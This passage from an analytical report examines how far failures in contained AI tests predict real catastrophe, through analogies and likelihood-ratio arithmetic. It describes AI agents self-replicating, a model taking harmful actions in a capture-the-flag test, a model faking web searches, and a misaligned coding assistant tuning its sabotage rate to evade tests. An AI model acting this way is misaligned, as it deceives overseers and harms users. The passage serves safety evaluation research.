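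Nobody knows whether the harms from AI failures follow a Pareto distribution, or what the exponent would be if they did. The example also makes contained tests look more informative than they are, because its testers see real harms of many sizes below the cap. In the September test the real harm was zero every time, so there is no pattern to extrapolate.

### Either side of a threshold

When a process spreads by copying itself, a small change in one number can decide whether it stays small or becomes enormous. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto other people's machines, and each copy makes m further copies on average before somebody removes it. If m is below 1, the expected total, counting the original, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), as with the neutrons in Fermi's pile. At m = 0.9, the process dies out after an average of 10 copies, but at m = 1.1 it can grow until it runs out of machines.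 The expected number of new copies in the fiftieth round is 0.005 at m = 0.9 and 117 at m = 1.1.

A tester who watches a single copy will have trouble telling which case it belongs to. If the number of further copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chances are:

| Further copies made | m = 0.9 | m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 33% |
| One | 37% | 37% |
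| Two | 16% | 20% |
| Three or more | 6% | 10% |

Testers would have to follow about 300 copies to distinguish the two with only a 5% chance of error either way. Watching whole outbreaks die out is less reassuring than it sounds. At m = 1.1, about 82% of outbreaks die out early by luck and the other 18% take off, so ten in a row would die out about 14% of the time.

The average number of machines each copy goes on to infect, m, depends on the network as well as the agent, so even a precise measurement on the testers' own closed network may not hold elsewhere. If each copy attacks ten machines, m is 0.9 when 9% of the attacks succeed and 1.1 when 11% do. A network with slightly older software or slightly slower security staff could therefore be on the other side of the threshold of 1. An error of two percentage points in the success rate would count as small in most evaluations, but here it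 can make the estimate of reach wrong by any amount.

### Small tests that do predict large outcomes

Some small tests can still predict large outcomes. Shipbuilders have towed model ships through tanks since the nineteenth century to find out how much power the full-sized ships will need. Most of a ship's resistance comes from the waves it makes and the friction of water along its hull. The wave pattern depends on the Froude number, V/√(gL), where V is the speed, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A 1:25 model towed at a fifth of the ship's speed has the same Froude number, so it makes the same waves in miniature.

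Friction depends on a different quantity, the Reynolds number, VL/ν, where ν is the viscosity of the water divided by its density. The model has a fifth of the ship's speed and a twenty-fifth of its length, so its Reynolds number is 125 times too small. Matching the ship's Reynolds number would mean towing the model at 25 times the ship's speed, and the model's waves would then no longer match the ship's.

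Naval architects get round this with theory. They calculate the friction with a formula fitted to experiments:

C = 0.075/(log₁₀ Re − 2)²

Here C is the friction coefficient, which measures friction relative to the size and speed of the hull, and Re is the Reynolds number. For a 100-metre ship at 10 metres per second, Re is about a billion and C is 0.0015. For the 4-metre model at 2 metres per second, Re is about 8 million and C is 0.0031, twice as high. The architects subtract the model's friction from its measured resistance, scale up the rest, and add the friction of the real ship. If the waves contribute 0.0010 in both cases, the total is 0.0041 for the model and 0.0025 for the ship. Without this correction, they would overestimate the ship's resistance by more than 60%.

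So the model gives the wrong friction, but people know how to correct it. They could also check the correction without risking much. In 1871, William Froude, the engineer who developed the method, had one warship tow another, HMS *Greyhound*, and compared the result with his model. If his prediction had been badly off, the navy would have lost a few days.

Nuclear regulators can't make that kind of check, because it would require melting down a reactor. Their position is closer to that of AI testers, but they do have a method for learning about large accidents from small events. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes it. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts enter the failures that occurred into a risk model of that plant and calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, allowing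 damage to the reactor core.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows the principle. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The core will suffer damage only if both backup generators fail, with a probability of 5% each, and the operators also fail to restore power in time, with a probability of 10%. If the failures are independent, the result is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00025

If one generator was already out for repair when the storm came, the result is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is twenty times higher. Nothing worse happened at the plant in the second case, but it was much closer to an accident. (If a single fault could disable both generators, the first figure would be too low.)

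The real models contain many more sequences of failures. Analysts first calculate the risk assuming the crew repairs nothing, then consider what the crew could have restored and how. They vary the uncertain assumptions to see how much the result changes. The plant's owner then has thirty days to review it. An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

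In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. It damaged the control cables of two reactors, and one of them lost all its emergency core cooling. The operators cooled it by other means, and the core survived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the probability of core damage, given the fire, at 0.4. The figure is 0.006 for the cracked nozzles, degraded reactor vessel lid and other faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. The two events were equally harmless if judged only by their actual consequences for the core.

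Davis-Besse had an earlier precursor in 1977, when a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The regulator set up the precursor programme in response to that accident and to earlier advice, so it calculated its figure for the 1977 event, one in a thousand, too late for it to serve as a warning.

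According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection added a tenth. Over the ten years to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. This is a real example of the Pareto problem, since anyone who missed those two events would have missed most of the risk. But the regulator could identify them because it had models of what else would have had to go wrong for each event to become an accident.

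The method still has gaps. Most of the plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, such as the Browns Ferry fire, so analysts have to judge those separately. The method also estimates the probability of core damage, not the amount of harm. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, so the harm to the public was small. To estimate casualties from a damaged core, analysts need further models of how the material escapes and where the wind carries it.

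### Castle Bravo

The forecasts for Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, were wrong about both the size of the explosion and where its effects would go. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that popular histories give a false explanation for the difference. Those histories say the designers overlooked how much lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would add to the explosion. Recent calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. A colleague at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes.

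The old story was plausible because lithium-7 was poorly understood. Between March and July 1954, the estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, rose more than sixfold. But Bates and Chadwick suspect that the forecast failed for another reason, perhaps an error in how the calculations described materials under extreme pressure and heat, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood. That is in some ways more worrying than the old story, because experts underestimated the result by a factor of two and, seventy years later, their successors still can't explain why.

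The fallout forecast did more harm. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that planners expected the inhabited atolls to be safe, but fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. Before the test, scientists had scaled up the measured fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert. After the test, others repeated the calculation with the true yield, which was about 14,000 times that of the Nevada explosion. Under the usual cube-root rule, this increases distances by a factor of about 24. Both calculations put the inhabited atolls well outside the area of dangerous fallout.

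The extrapolation failed because a large explosion on a coral reef puts its debris in a different place than the smaller Nevada tests did. The planners had expected the dangerous fallout to come from a column about 15 miles wide, below the stratosphere, but most of it came from a cloud in the stratosphere up to 100 miles wide, with particles large enough to fall back within hours. The planners could not have learned this from the Nevada data, and they had little confidence in the scaled-up map, partly because dry desert soil is so unlike wet coral.

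They also had results from an almost full-scale test, a 10.4-megaton explosion in 1952. It left so little fallout that scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris, and many assumed that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. The task force did not treat this as proven, and it kept its rule that the high winds must blow away from the inhabited islands. But it expected any debris from that height to take more than 12 hours to come down, by which time it would no longer be dangerous. People were wrongly reassured by the 1952 test because they hadn't found out where the missing debris went.

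Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the unexpected yield as the cause of the contamination, because a bomb of the expected size would still have made an enormous stratospheric cloud. A 7-megaton explosion later in the same series produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. Predicting the yield correctly would therefore not have protected the islanders.

### Whether a partial model can still bound the harm

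People who want to scale up an AI test failure have much less to work with than any of these forecasters. They have no quantity like the Froude number that they could hold constant between a contained agent and a powerful one to make the two behave alike, and no list of the remaining barriers with a failure rate for each. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but concede that neither side has an agreed measure, so the gap remains a way of organising questions. A capable agent, unlike a generator, might also look for the moment when its failure would do most damage. If it did, multiplying average failure rates would give too low an answer.

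However, people can run a system safely without predicting the harm, as long as they know it can't exceed some limit. A crude model may be enough to establish that limit. Suppose an agent controls a bank account with $10,000 in it and can affect nothing else. Even if it stole from the account in 82% of runs, the expected loss would be at most $8,200 per run, and nobody would need to know its motives or how likely extreme losses are. Similarly, if a model can run only on a scarce type of server, the number of those servers limits how many copies can be active at once, whether or not the model is above the threshold for spreading.

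Castle Bravo partly supports the reply. Eleven days before the test, the bomb's designers sent the task force a best estimate of the yield and an upper limit. The best estimate was wrong by a factor of two, but the actual yield of 15 megatons was within the upper limit. Before the designers sent these figures, William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had told his staff to plan aircraft distances for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

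The task force had tried to be cautious about fallout as well. It assumed that dangerous fallout would last 12 hours, though experience suggested 6, allowed for smaller particles than earlier planners had, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These margins didn't protect the atolls because they were added to a prediction of the cloud that was wrong. A limit on harm can fail if the people who set it overlook a way the harm could happen. For example, the $10,000 limit would fail if the agent could talk an employee into transferring more.

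If an agent has only a few narrow permissions, people can list and check the routes by which it could cause harm, so partial models can bound the harm quite well. The list for an agent with broad skills and open access to the internet is so long that most people would trust no limit short of harm to the whole world. Unfortunately, people most want to bound the failures of this second kind of agent. Any limit also applies only to the system in its present surroundings, and a new tool or permission can quickly make it obsolete.

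### Whether later failures are worse

If harm grows with a system's power, the date of a failure matters as well as its probability. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would then fall from a greater height. They argue that safety measures for AI may similarly delay a failure until the system is powerful enough to do more harm.

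Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If the argument is sound, people shouldn't provide AI safety. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to name the false premise. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

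The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI without safety measures will fail early and cause 10 units of harm, while AI with them will fail later and cause 30. If failure is certain, the safety measures triple the harm. If they instead give a more than two-in-three chance that no failure ever happens, the expected harm is below 10 units and they are worth having. The chance needed is higher when the later failure would be worse, and it must exceed 99% if that failure would cause 1,000 units.

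Cappelen and colleagues doubt "optimism", their name for the view that safety can improve fast enough to stay ahead. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, rules or switches, which limits how reliable it can get. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. If people use AI itself to strengthen their defences, attack and defence may stay level on average, but a brief lapse will do more damage the later it comes. These are reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect, but they are far from showing that failure is certain.

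Another reply, "mitigation", accepts that AI will fail and tries to reduce the harm. Cappelen and colleagues object that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it, and that some losses are permanent. They add that mitigation may make the time of failure less predictable, which increases the average harm if harm grows at an increasing rate. For example, if harm is the square of the time, a failure at time 10 does 100 units of harm, but an even chance of failure at time 5 or time 15 does 125 on average. They allow for an exception. If the climber had handles fixed to the rock, she could climb higher but could also grab one as she fell, so a higher fall might hurt her less.

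Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for replies that look beyond the first failure. On one version, the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster, which they regard as a dangerous gamble. Another version uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If people can save only the village, they should, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that preventing small accidents might attract investment and bring a large one sooner.

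The version that matters most for contained tests holds that people learn from a failure and prevent or soften the next one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. This seems too quick, because learning is supposed to make the second climb different from the first. Their better objection is that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing for good.

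The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a failure in a contained test isn't the first failure that their premises are about. Such tests might still offer a way out of the puzzle, because they let the climber fall from four feet as often as anyone likes. But if developers use them to remove the faults they can see and keep building more powerful systems, the first real failure may come later and do more harm. Whether the tests help then depends on whether the repairs also work on faults that nobody has seen.

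## How much one test failure should change a forecast

Even if a test failure provides no information about how much harm a catastrophe would do, it can still make a catastrophe look more probable. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and people update their odds by multiplying them by it:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | hypothesis 1) / P(observation | hypothesis 2)

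Suppose you have the record of one run from the September 2026 capture-the-flag test, and it is equally likely to come from Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Severely harmful actions occurred in 82% of Mythos 5's runs and 12% of Sonnet 5's. If the record contains such an action, the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.12, or about 6.8, and the probability that the run is Mythos 5's rises from 50% to 87%. If the candidates were instead Mythos 5.1 (33%) and Opus 5 (31%), the same action would be just as alarming but would barely help you tell the models apart, raising the probability of Mythos 5.1 from 50% to only 52%.

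### A clean result and a single failure

Bandana Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, applies this reasoning to benchmarks made of harmful requests, which testers send to a model to see whether it complies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, the share of prompts that get a harmful answer. The rate is p if risk is elevated and rp if risk is acceptable, where r is less than 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5 because a halved rate is the most common claim in safety reports.

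With n independent prompts, the chance of no harmful answers is (1 − p)^n under elevated risk and (1 − rp)^n under acceptable risk. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

The ratio for exactly one harmful answer is

(1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n−1)

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, and harm rates of 0.001 for elevated risk and 0.0005 for acceptable risk. The probability of a clean result, with no harmful answers, is 59% under elevated risk and 77% under acceptable risk, a ratio of 0.77. The probability of exactly one harmful answer is 31% under elevated risk and 20% under acceptable risk, a ratio of 1.54. If someone starts with a 50% probability of elevated risk, a clean result lowers it to 44% and one harmful answer raises it to 61%.

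Other harm rates give very different results, still with 520 prompts and r = 0.5:

| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Harmful answers expected if elevated | Harmful answers expected if acceptable | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
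| 0.001% | 0.0052 | 0.0026 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. At a harm rate of 1%, testers would expect about five harmful answers from the riskier system, so getting none is strong evidence against elevated risk, at about 14 to 1. Even getting one is evidence against elevated risk, at about 7 to 1, because the riskier system would usually have produced more. At 0.001%, testers expect no harmful answers under either hypothesis, so they learn almost nothing from getting none. A harmful answer would double the odds of elevated risk, because it is twice as likely under that hypothesis.

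Somewhere in between, the two observations carry equal evidence in opposite directions. Kaur's formula for that harm rate is

p ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the rate of harmful answers is 0.00133. The clean result then divides the odds by about 1.41, and the harmful answer multiplies them by the same factor. At higher rates, the clean result is the stronger evidence. At twice 0.00133, one harmful answer doesn't change the odds, and above that it counts in the system's favour. Larger benchmarks lower the rate at which the two results are equally strong, to about 0.000007 for 100,000 prompts.

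People worried about catastrophe mostly care about very low harm rates, where it takes many clean prompts to shift the odds much. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds tenfold towards safety takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 460,514 at 0.001%. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't shift the odds even twofold once the rate is below about 0.0014%.

The example also understates how much a single failure can matter. Its two hypothesized rates differ only by a factor of two, so one harmful answer can at most double the odds that the rate is elevated. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the elevated one (0.00001 against 0.001), one harmful answer in 520 would multiply those odds by about 60, while no harmful answers would multiply them by 0.6. The weight of a failure therefore depends heavily on how well people expect a safe system to behave.

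### Tests that safe and unsafe systems both fail

Kaur extends the method to experts who adapt their attacks as they go, replacing the harm rates with the probability that a whole campaign gets harmful behaviour out of an unsafe system and the probability that it does so with an acceptable one. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, a successful campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 9 and an unsuccessful one divides them by 9. At harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, testers with a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds as much as one unsuccessful campaign. But if both probabilities are 0.9, neither result changes the odds, because the attackers are skilled enough to succeed as often against acceptable systems as against unsafe ones.

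To decide how much a test failure should change a forecast, a reader needs to know how often the attack succeeds on unsafe systems and how often it succeeds on acceptable ones. Developers who publish only one attack success rate leave out half of this information. Testers can estimate the first rate by running the same attack on a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability. The second is harder to estimate because they would need a model that they know is acceptable.

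A failure is also weaker evidence when testers have tried many scenarios and report only that the model failed at least one. If an unsafe system fails a scenario 30% of the time and a safe system fails it 5% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 6. But if testers try 50 independent scenarios like this, a safe system has a 92% chance of failing at least one, and an unsafe system almost certainly will. Learning only that a model failed at least one test then multiplies the odds by just 1.08. The number of failures would be far more informative, since a safe system would fail 2.5 scenarios on average and an unsafe one about 15.

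### What a reproduced failure proves

Whether a system can ever produce a harmful output is a different question from how often it does. For the first question, Kaur compares a system that can produce the output under some procedure with one that cannot under any procedure. Let ε be the probability that testers would wrongly report a reproduced failure from an incapable system. A reproduced failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. For a rare behaviour, a clean result has a ratio close to 1, because a capable system would probably have given a clean result too. No clean result can disprove the capability, because testers can never try every prompt.

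Kaur says the 100 can't validly be compared with the benchmark's 0.77 to show that failures are far more informative than passes, because the two numbers bear on different questions. A ratio of 100 favours the claim that the system can do this, but it doesn't measure how often the system does it, which could be once a day or once a century.

Testers have to look at what happened in the run to keep ε low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a bare pass or fail misled people. On τ-Bench Airline, a set of simulated customer service tasks, errors and ambiguities in the tasks made agents look nearly 50% less reliable than they were. That was a test of skill, but a badly specified task can produce a false safety failure in the same way. The paper also points out that an agent that fails through a small syntax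 error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's code.

### From a trait to a catastrophe

The ratios so far apply to what the testers counted, such as harmful answers. A catastrophe is a different event, so forecasters need a way to connect the two, usually a trait that could cause both, such as a willingness to cross stated limits to finish a task.

An example with invented numbers shows how much gets lost on the way. Forecasters start with a probability of 0.1 that a system has the dangerous trait. The system fails the test with probability 0.3 if it has the trait and 0.05 if it doesn't. After one failure,

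P(trait | failure) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.4

Now let the probability of catastrophe be 0.02 with the trait and 0.001 without it. The forecast changes as follows:

before: 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029

after: 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0086

In this example, the test failure makes the trait four times as probable and a catastrophe about three times as probable, but the chance of a catastrophe is still below 1%. The failure's likelihood ratio is 6 for the trait and only about 3 for a catastrophe. The second ratio is lower because nearly a third of the catastrophes come from systems without the trait, and most systems with the trait never cause one.

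If the system had passed, the forecast would have fallen from 0.0029 to 0.0024. A pass changes the forecast much less than a failure does because forecasters had put the probability of a pass at 92.5%.

The rise after a failure is a product of two factors:

change in forecast = change in P(trait) × (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.3 × 0.019 = 0.0057

The test result affects only the first factor. Nobody can get the 0.02 from a contained test, since that would mean releasing many powerful systems with the trait and counting the catastrophes. Forecasters have to take it from theory, from comparisons with other technologies or from their own judgement, and it matters enormously:

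| Probability of catastrophe if the trait is present | Forecast before the test | Forecast after one failure | Forecast if the trait were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.0029 | 0.0086 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.0209 | 0.0806 | 0.2 |

Forecasters in the first and last rows see the same failure and agree on what it implies for the trait, but the forecast in the last row rises about 200 times as much as the forecast in the first. The final column shows the most anyone could learn from a perfect test of the trait.

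All of this assumes that once forecasters know whether the system has the trait, the test result gives them no further information about catastrophe. That could easily be false. If the system needed great skill to do what it did, the failure is also evidence of capability, and 0.02 may be too low. Developers may also repair the system after the failure. If the repairs halve the probability that the trait is still there, from 0.4 to 0.2, the forecast falls from 0.0086 to 0.0048. And a system that fails openly isn't hiding its faults, so it may be less dangerous than one that has the same trait and passes.

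Some forecasters have estimated how much test results would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 22 people with opposed views. By the end, the median "concerned" participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would change their forecasts, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

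Even so, the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative the better questions were with a sceptic whose forecast starts at 1%. One answer, which has a 20% chance of occurring, raises the forecast to about 3.4%, and any other answer lowers it to 0.4%. The bad answer roughly triples the forecast, as the failure did in the invented chain, but still leaves it far below 20%.

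### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The chain took the failure rates as known, but developers may have only 1,000 test queries for a model that will answer billions, so they can easily miss a rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast behaviours that don't appear in the small sample. The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. If it complies with a request once in 10,000 tries, the query has an "elicitation probability" of 0.0001. This probability is much higher for some queries than for others.

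They estimate this probability for every query in the sample and extrapolate from the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. For example, if Q is 10^(−6) for one query in 100 and 10^(−4) for one in 1,000, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third to 2.67 for one in 10,000, and then to 1.78 for one in 100,000. So the forecast is that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will work about 1.7% of the time, although the most dangerous of the first 1,000 worked only about 0.01% of the time.

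Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These errors are less serious than they sound, because many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

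Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying data out. From a small sample of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer that any prompt in a larger set would produce. The average error was 0.05 overall and 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice.

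Most of the chemical and biological experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a proxy for harmful answers in general. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

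They also found that a small change in wording can matter more than any of these errors. The estimated chance that one of Meta's Llama models would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million when it was asked for the best way to "spread xenophobic attitudes", but 28% when it was asked for the leading method to "encourage xenophobic stances". A precise estimate for one query can therefore be a very poor guide to another with nearly the same meaning.

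In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but found 35.2, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

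These forecasts estimate how often a failure will occur but not how severe it will be. Jones and colleagues classify each output as showing the behaviour or not, then extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. With more queries, a developer should expect more sets of dangerous instructions, but the method can't estimate how many people would follow them or how many would get hurt. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of query after release as testers did before, and Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. If the failure depends on a tool that earlier models never had, even a much larger set of old conversations might not reveal it.

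Researchers can also extrapolate severity if they can safely observe it in the laboratory. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that severity exceeds a chosen threshold, sometimes from as few as 200 evaluations. Their experiments measure severity by how long an answer is or how much it repeats itself. A model can produce 10,000 unnecessary words in a contained test, but it can't cause real casualties there because of the severity cap.

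Estimates of how often the rarest events occur can be badly wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small models. Some methods returned exactly zero when they found no example, and another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer the overestimates. If forecasters calculate a likelihood ratio using a false zero as the chance that a safe system fails, a single failure makes them certain that the system is unsafe.

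### What breaks the calculations

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. In the invented chain, one failure multiplied the odds of the trait by 6. Ten independent failures would multiply them by about 60 million, which is far too much for ten runs of one scenario. There might be a 5% chance that the scenario has a fault that makes every system fail every time. Even a system without the trait would then have at least a 5% chance of failing all ten runs, so the combined likelihood ratio could not exceed 20, however many times testers repeated the scenario. The probability of the trait would stay below 69%, and the forecast of catastrophe below about 0.014, unless testers also used different scenarios.

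Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts that share a template. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent ones. With 25 per template, they would count as about 153. Similarly, an expert who sends 100 messages in an adaptive attack, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

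Even published counts can be ambiguous about the unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four cases are prompts rather than individual answers. A reader therefore can't work out what share of the answers was harmful, which is what a user would want to know.

A more serious problem arises if the model adjusts its behaviour to the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of its tasks at random, 1,000 clean tests reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant would choose its rate of sabotage. If it can't distinguish tests from real use, and aims only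 to maximise the sabotage it gets away with, its best rate is about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it plants an average of 10 security flaws in 10,000 uses. If a misaligned assistant would behave this way, 1,000 clean tests reduce the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

If the assistant can always recognise a test, it always passes, and the probability stays at 50%. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in between, where some real tasks contain a clear sign that they are real. The assistant might then behave well until it sees such a sign, and more tests would not help catch it.

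The strategic assistant would never fail a test that it recognised, but a harmless system might fail one because it believes that nobody real can get hurt. This raises the failure rate among systems without the dangerous trait. If that rate in the chain were 0.25 instead of 0.05, one failure would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. It would raise the probability of the trait from 0.1 to only 0.12, and the forecast of catastrophe from 0.0029 to 0.0032. Someone who thinks that Mythos 5 would have found an excuse to attack on a real network too can keep the 0.05 and triple the forecast. Someone who thinks that it attacked in the September test only because it recognised the test should hardly change the forecast.

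## Whether the laboratory failure has the same cause as the one feared

It is unclear whether Claude Mythos 5 attacked because it had recognised that it was in a simulation or because it would use any excuse to finish an impossible task. Only the second cause would carry over to a real network. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of doubt for years, mostly about animal experiments.

### The extrapolator's circle

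Toxicologists give a suspected poison to rats because they can't give it to people. The result is useful only if rats resemble people in the ways that determine the poison's effect. To check this, they seem to need to know how the poison acts in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

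Researchers could get around this problem by assuming that a result carries over unless somebody knows of a relevant difference. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Researchers could also treat the animal result as a hypothesis and test it on people, but they usually study animals because they can't run that test.

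Steel's own answer is to compare the mechanism in animals and people at a few well-chosen points. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out the method with a chain of causes:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Here C is exposure to the poison, Y is cancer, and the letters in between are the steps by which the body processes the poison. Researchers first work out the whole chain in the animal. Then they identify the steps where humans are most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome, and compare only those. The most useful step to compare is a late one that every effect of the poison has to pass through, such as E. If exposure still changes E in humans, no difference at an earlier step has blocked the poison's effect.

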